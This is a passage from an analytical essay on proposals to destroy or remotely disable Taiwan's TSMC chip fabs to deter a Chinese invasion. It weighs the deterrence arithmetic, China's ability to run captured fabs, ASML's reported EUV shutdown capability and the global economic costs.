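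The automatic trigger is meant to take the choice away from them. McKinney says in his 2024 reply that *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese series of science-fiction novels, was part of the inspiration. In the novels, humans hold off an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of both worlds, which would doom both. The comparison is apt but not encouraging, because in the last book the aliens attack as soon as control of the broadcast passes to someone they judge unwilling to use it.

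It is also hard to choose when the trigger should go off. If it destroys the fabs as soon as Chinese forces land, Taiwan loses its main industry even if it then repels the invasion. If it waits until defeat is certain, Chinese troops may already be inside the plants. A false alarm in peacetime would be a catastrophe, and McKinney later listed avoiding accidents as an advantage of shutting the machines down remotely. A blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island might not set off the trigger.

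McKinney and Harris also want Taiwan's leaders to commit publicly to the threat. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders who make a public threat lose political support at home if they back down, which makes the threat easier to believe. This probably would not work in Taiwan, because voters are unlikely to punish a president for dropping a plan they dislike. Chan thinks the plan would be unpopular there, and the reactions to Moulton's remark in 2023 suggest he is right.

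The United States, by contrast, would still benefit from keeping the fabs out of China's hands after a Chinese victory, and Americans would not have to live among the ruins. That makes an American threat easier to believe in some ways, although hitting Chinese troops would risk starting the war Washington had just avoided, or restarting one it had just lost. But Washington could hardly announce such a threat in advance without damaging the trust of the Taiwanese, whom it wanted to resist China. Harris moved even further from O'Brien's position in a 2022 paper for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, arguing that Taiwan and its neighbours should take the lead in deterring China, with America in a supporting role.

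### A worked example

A small calculation helps to locate the disagreements. It is illustrative only, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that Beijing attacks if

p(B + V) − C > 0

where p is the chance of success, B is the political value of Taiwan to Beijing, V is the value of working fabs and C is the cost of the war. Zero stands for leaving things as they are. If an invasion is certain to trigger the destruction of the fabs, V disappears and China suffers an extra loss, D, whether it wins or not. Beijing then attacks only if

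pB − C − D > 0

Suppose p = 0.6, B = 100, V = 10, C = 60 and D = 5. Without the threat, the value of attacking is 0.6 × 110 − 60 = 6, so Beijing attacks. With the threat, it is 60 − 60 − 5 = −5, so Beijing does not. If B is 150 instead, the threat lowers the value from 36 to 25, and Beijing still attacks. The threat lowers the value of attacking by 11 in both cases, but with the other numbers unchanged, it changes Beijing's decision only if B is between 90 and about 108.

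These results assume Beijing is certain the threat is real. If it puts the chance at q, the result for B = 100 becomes 6 − 11q, so the threat deters Beijing only if q is at least about 55 percent. An American threat to destroy the fabs only after a Chinese victory, of the kind people heard in O'Brien's remarks, gives p(B − D) − C, or −3. If Beijing believed that threat, it would deter almost as well as the automatic trigger. In this example, Beijing's belief in the threat matters more than whether the fabs are destroyed at the start or end of the war.

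Chan's main objection is that D is small. He calls the loss of chips "simply another cost" for Xi Jinping to consider, alongside much greater ones. A thriving high-tech sector matters to the Communist Party, he writes, but the Party can survive without one, and Xi has accepted large economic losses before to tighten its control. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone exceed $600 billion a year and that a war would probably stop most of them. A war and the resulting sanctions would also interrupt Taiwan's chip exports whether or not anyone blew up a fab. Much of that loss would therefore already be part of C, so D may be even smaller than it looks.

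This is a good objection to the claim that destroying TSMC would ruin China, but it doesn't change V. If D is zero and B is 100, the result is zero, so Beijing no longer has a reason to attack. More than half of the threat's effect in the example comes from removing the prize.

Chan thinks TSMC would be better used to respond to harassment short of war, such as Chinese incursions into Taiwan's air defence zone. Taiwan could quietly slow the expansion of TSMC's plant in Nanjing or hold back chip exports. The logic is sound, because even a loss that is trivial compared with the damage from a war may far exceed what China gains by sending a few more aircraft.

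Sacks, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that B far outweighs everything else, as in the case where B = 150. China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed, and in his view would want it just as much if it were a poor farming island. If Beijing does attack, it will have already accepted the economic consequences. So it would not invade to gain TSMC or hold back for fear of losing it.

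McKinney replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded because the expected losses have outweighed the gains. He argues that the chip industry is now part of that calculation, and that a threat to it can help deter an invasion by changing the balance slightly. He is right that Beijing's long-standing ambition does not settle the matter, because a small change in expected losses could still affect its decision. But a small change matters only if Beijing is close to attacking, and neither he nor Sacks can show how close it is. McKinney also says the practical effect is hard to measure.

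McKinney has some evidence that V is more than zero for China. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist, called for seizing TSMC to protect China's industrial security. That December the columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard" for transforming China's economy. McKinney admits that two commentators do not prove the point. They show that some educated people in China think TSMC is worth taking, which is inconsistent with Sacks's argument, but they do not show that Xi thinks so.

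Cliff doubts that anyone can do the calculation. He argues that governments are not single, rational decision-makers and that China's leaders care more about keeping power than about the country's overall good. Their legitimacy depends on rising living standards and on recovering lost territory, above all Taiwan. If they thought they were about to lose Taiwan permanently, they would accept almost any loss to prevent it. He also considers the value of unification almost entirely symbolic, because China already gets nearly all the material benefits through trade and travel. Outsiders can't quantify that symbolic value, so an American planner couldn't tell whether B was 100 or 500.

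That seriously weakens any claim to know that the threat would work. It does less to weaken the claim that the threat would help, and Cliff himself says that anything that makes an attack more harmful to China can only help deter it. His point about legitimacy can also support the case for the threat, since a party that depends on rising living standards has reason to fear a long economic crisis.

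Cliff would rely mainly on denial, and the example shows why. Stronger defences lower p, and because p multiplies everything Beijing hopes to gain, they still work when B is high. With B at 150 and the fabs intact, cutting p from 0.6 to 0.35 turns +36 into −4. Destroying the fabs would have a similar effect only if D were at least six times as large. If McKinney and Harris are right that America can no longer lower p by much, denial's advantage is theoretical. McKinney now wants to use both methods. *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Hinck, 2025) treats the ability to stop an invasion, the punishment for attempting one and the benefits of peace as tools to be used together.

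In the same volume, McKinney says the silicon shield restrained China from 2000 to 2022, the year Washington imposed broad controls on advanced chip sales to China. He had warned in 2024 that such controls weaken the threat, because China loses less from the fabs' destruction if it has already learned to do without Taiwan's best chips. In the example, this makes D smaller. But if China's efforts to make its own advanced chips fail, the controls also make TSMC more tempting to seize, which makes V larger. The threat then deters mainly by denying China working fabs, and that works only if Beijing expects to be able to run the fabs it captures.

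## Could China run captured fabs, and what would destroying them cost?

An army that seized TSMC's fabs would get the buildings, the machines and any supplies on site. To keep making advanced chips, it would also need spare parts, chemicals, software and skilled staff, and most of these come from countries friendly to Taiwan or from Taiwanese people.

### What a fab needs from outside

The EUV machines would probably fail first. Their maker, ASML, depends on two German firms, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. In May 2024 a Bloomberg article carried by TechCentral cited people who said that EUV machines need constant upkeep and quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. In 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, voiced suspicions that ASML's EUV technology had leaked to China. According to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*, ASML answered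 that the machines need continuing maintenance by its own employees. ASML had reason to stress this in its own defense, but Bloomberg's sources had described the same dependence on the company two years earlier.

TSMC can do part of the maintenance itself. ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which they do some of the routine work, so experienced TSMC staff might keep a few machines running for a while with parts from the others. By 2024 ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines, and TSMC had bought more of them than any other chipmaker, so China would have many to strip for parts.

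American companies supply many of the other machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research make tools that lay down thin films on the silicon wafer, and KLA makes tools that find tiny defects. Installed tools would keep running until parts wore out, and China is better placed to replace some of them than to replace EUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in deposition and etching equipment, but this is easy to do because KLA specialises in inspection. Swapping one tool for another is also slow, because engineers tune each production step to a particular machine.

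Japan supplies specialty chemicals, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. A fab can stockpile these, but photoresist deteriorates in storage, so the stock would last months rather than years. A captured fab would need design software less urgently, because chip designers use it before an order reaches the fab, and a fab that already has the patterned plates for a chip can keep printing it. China has also been able to buy such software from America since July 2025, when the Trump administration lifted its restrictions, according to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026).

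China could stop TSMC's engineers from leaving, but it would have trouble making them do good work. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and an unwilling engineer could ruin a batch without anyone being able to prove it was deliberate.

### The case that demolition is unnecessary

Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, based his remark about the golden hen on this dependence, and Mark Liu did the same when he said an invasion would leave TSMC's factories "non-operable". Hetzner (2022), in *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, explains that the factories depend on easily disrupted supplies from abroad, ranging from chemicals to diagnostic software. Both men wanted to discourage an invasion, and Liu also wanted to reassure customers, but what is publicly known about EUV maintenance supports what they said, at least for the first months after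 an invasion.

In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sacks therefore argued that Washington could bar American companies from supporting the fabs after a Chinese takeover. Even if the fabs were never bombed, the firms China inherited would then be unable to maintain their existing equipment, let alone keep up with competitors.

This plan's weak point is that governments would have to keep up the embargo for years, under pressure from companies desperate for chips. American policy has not been steady even in peacetime. Pham and Scholten note that after lifting the software restrictions, the Trump administration eased licensing for Nvidia's H200 AI chip in January 2026 and later cleared sales to around ten Chinese companies. A war would harden attitudes, but governments could still lift an embargo more easily than anyone could rebuild destroyed fabs.

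Morris Chang's prediction that TSMC would not survive a war concerns damage, not access to supplies. It is least convincing in the cases where denying China the fabs matters most, because the fabs might survive almost undamaged if Taiwan surrendered after a blockade or a short campaign.

McKinney thinks that assurances like Chen's "functioned almost as invitations to take TSMC". He accepts that the industry depends on foreign suppliers but expects Chinese engineers to find a good-enough solution eventually. He notes that Chinese firms have used deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV, to make more advanced chips than many outsiders thought possible. He thinks the threat of a chip shortage lasting only a few years is a poor deterrent against a government that plans further ahead.

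### How far China has got on its own

China has been trying to build its own EUV machine. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters reporting in StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and the team was struggling to match the precision of Western optics. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

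Newer reports suggest that even 2030 may be optimistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. Its output is 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds, and a light source is only one component. The experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are futile.

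These forecasts are about building a complete machine, which is harder than keeping a captured one running. China would need to replace only the parts that wore out, and it would have working examples to copy. McKinney's "in time" could therefore come sooner than China's first home-grown EUV machine. How much sooner is a guess, because nobody has tried to run an EUV fab against its supplier's wishes.

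Progress without EUV is easier to measure. According to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025), the research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone in December 2025 and said its Kirin 9030 processor, made by SMIC, showed China's most advanced domestic chip manufacturing so far. A later teardown, described in Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026), placed the process in the 7-nanometre class, which TSMC reached in 2018. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than its foreign rivals. Huawei has also filed patents on quadruple patterning, which prints finer lines by repeating steps on older machines. According to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), it is unclear whether this method can produce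 cutting-edge chips.

China is also short of capacity. About 15 Chinese AI chip companies are competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre production, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own advanced DUV machines in 2026, but James puts the rate at five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

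This shortage is a problem for Chen's argument, which is strongest for the newest fabs. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips using only DUV machines, which Chinese engineers have years of experience with. An older TSMC line would still need Japanese chemicals and foreign parts, but it might be much easier to restart than an EUV line, and it would give China more of what its AI companies lack. So "no golden eggs" is too strong a claim to make about every TSMC plant in Taiwan.

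There is some evidence that Beijing isn't counting on using captured fabs. A September 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations says that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. The article argues that a government planning to seize the fabs would not be reducing its industry's dependence on them. But a government that expected a war to interrupt its chip supply would also reduce that dependence, even if it hoped to capture the fabs.

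### Switching the machines off

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML can shut down its EUV machines remotely, which would disable the fabs without explosives. According to the sources, ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when they met to discuss the threat to Taiwan. American officials had privately raised concerns about that threat with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

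McKinney welcomed Bloomberg's report of a remote shutdown switch as a modified version of his own idea. The switch could disable all the machines at nearly the same time, and he thinks involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. He also writes that the Dutch government has "exercised using" the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

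Dutch involvement could also weaken the threat. *The cost of conflict* (2024), a study by the Hague research institute HCSS, finds that Dutch chip companies rely heavily on sales to both Taiwan and China. A Dutch government might hesitate to give the order in an ambiguous crisis, such as a blockade, when it could still save trade with China. It would have much less trade to lose after a full invasion.

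McKinney acknowledges that the shutdown command might not arrive if China cut Taiwan's main internet cables and jammed communications before landing. Taiwan connects to the internet through fifteen fibre-optic cables, and Chinese vessels have already cut the two that serve the outlying island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. When he wrote, in December 2024, Taiwan was arranging backup through OneWeb, a satellite network he considers easier to jam than Starlink.

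The objection is serious for a switch that only ASML can operate from the Netherlands. But Bloomberg's sources said TSMC can also disable the machines, and its staff work beside them. Cutting the cables would not stop those staff from acting, although they would have to decide quickly and might fear what Chinese troops would do to them.

The shutdown has two other limits. Bloomberg described it only for EUV machines, so the older lines that could ease China's shortage might be unaffected. It would also leave the disabled machines in China's hands. The Shenzhen team built its prototype partly with components from older, second-hand ASML equipment, and Taiwan's fabs would give such a team dozens of complete EUV machines to study and strip for parts. Only physical destruction would keep that hardware from China, which gives McKinney and Harris a better argument for demolition than the one about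 production.

### Do supply chokepoints prevent wars?

Pham and Scholten apply Chen's reasoning to international conflict in general. Conquest can benefit the conqueror when the valuable resource comes with the land, as with the oil fields Japan seized in Southeast Asia in the Second World War. The benefit is much smaller when production depends on inputs the conqueror cannot capture. Pham and Scholten would replace the silicon shield with a "silicon testudo", named after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. In their version, the whole network of suppliers protects Taiwan, and a TSMC that could make everything itself would be a reason to invade. In terms of the earlier example, they think V, the value of working fabs to China, is low even without a threat to destroy them.

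They tested the theory in a journal article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which uses qualitative comparative analysis to study which international crises escalated. They describe each crisis as a combination of conditions, such as the kind of trade between the two sides, and look for combinations that tend to go with escalation or restraint. The article concludes that complex supply chains have a pacifying effect on the whole, and a stronger one than ordinary trade. It then uses a case study of the chip industry to illustrate how this might work for Taiwan.

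The study's main finding is that chokepoints lower the chance of war, but this kind of analysis can't show by how much, so nobody can use it to put a number on Taiwan's safety. Its sample also includes only disputes that became crises, so it will miss any cases where dependence on foreign suppliers prevented a crisis. If a government enters a crisis having already accepted the economic damage, dependence may not restrain it. Few past crises involved a good whose production was as concentrated as that of advanced chips. The case study can't fill that gap, because the peace in the Taiwan Strait has other possible explanations, including American military power.

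Pham and Scholten agree with McKinney that export controls weaken the protection over time by pushing China to replace foreign suppliers. But they think it highly unlikely that any country could bypass the entire chain, whereas he thinks a good-enough substitute would do. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits both views, since China is still far from a complete EUV supply chain but has produced useful chips without one.

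### What losing the fabs would cost

Michèle Flournoy objected to Moulton's remark at the Milken Institute, saying that destroying TSMC would have a "two trillion dollar economic impact" on the world in the first year and bring manufacturing everywhere to a standstill. McKinney quotes her and calls the argument strange, because an invasion would already have done enormous damage to Taiwan and the world economy. He also thinks she implied that the United States should keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan.

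McKinney is right that the whole two trillion dollars cannot be attributed to demolition. The loss from demolition is the difference between the losses in a war that destroys the fabs and those in a war that leaves them standing. If Liu and Chen are correct that the fabs would stop anyway, this difference is close to zero in the first year. Anyone who says that China could never run the fabs therefore has to accept that destroying them would add little to the immediate loss. But this reasoning also weakens McKinney's argument, because it shrinks D, the extra loss that his threat imposes on China.

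Demolition would be most costly if Taiwan survived. After a failed invasion, suppliers could return and restart an intact fab, whereas rebuilding a ruined one would take years. If, for illustration, rebuilding took three years longer than restarting and the world lost $1 trillion in each of those years (half of Flournoy's figure, because companies would find other suppliers), the total loss would be $3 trillion. With a 30 percent chance that Taiwan holds out with its fabs intact, early demolition would have an expected cost of $900 billion. With a 5 percent chance, the expected cost would be $150 billion. The estimate depends mainly on how likely Taiwan is to win, which McKinney and Harris also dispute with those who favour stronger defences.

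This makes a reversible shutdown attractive. It would stop production as demolition would, but ASML could presumably switch the machines back on if Taiwan won. Critics of demolition have similarly warned that it would make the worst outcome permanent. McKinney replies that permanence is the purpose, because China might hope to undo anything less. He has a point about deterrence, but Taiwan and its customers would bear the lasting damage.

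Destroying the fabs would hurt American customers more than Chinese ones. In 2022 North America provided about 65 percent of TSMC's revenue and China about 10 percent, according to Hetzner. Revenue shares are a rough guide to the damage, since many chips sold to American companies end up in products assembled in China, but they suggest that much of it would have fallen on the United States, the country O'Brien expected to destroy the fabs.

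### AI chips and Arizona

AI has made that imbalance worse. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the AI race has increased Taiwan's importance to Washington more than to Beijing. American dependence on Taiwan also extends well beyond TSMC. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, relies on Taiwanese companies to package chips and assemble servers for its Helios AI system. Destroying TSMC's fabs would cut off this supply. Letting China run them, however, could give its AI companies the production capacity they lack, which is the more realistic part of O'Brien's OPEC argument.

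TSMC's plants in Arizona could partly reduce American dependence on Taiwan. The company's total planned investment in the United States reached $265 billion in 2026, and Trump has said he expects the country to account for half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. However, planned investment is a poor measure of output, and shortages of labour and water are obstacles to production. Taiwanese companies may also still be needed to turn Arizona wafers into finished AI servers. To replace Taiwan, the United States would need the capacity to carry out those later stages and enough engineers to run the fabs.

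As Arizona's output grows, America will lose less if Taiwan's fabs are destroyed. That would make an American threat to destroy them more believable, but it would also weaken the economic reason to defend the island. Pham and Scholten worry about that weaker reason to defend Taiwan, although they do not oppose the Arizona plants. They support building some fabs in allied countries as a hedge, provided that production still depends on suppliers in several of them, but they oppose trying to move the whole supply chain to the United States.
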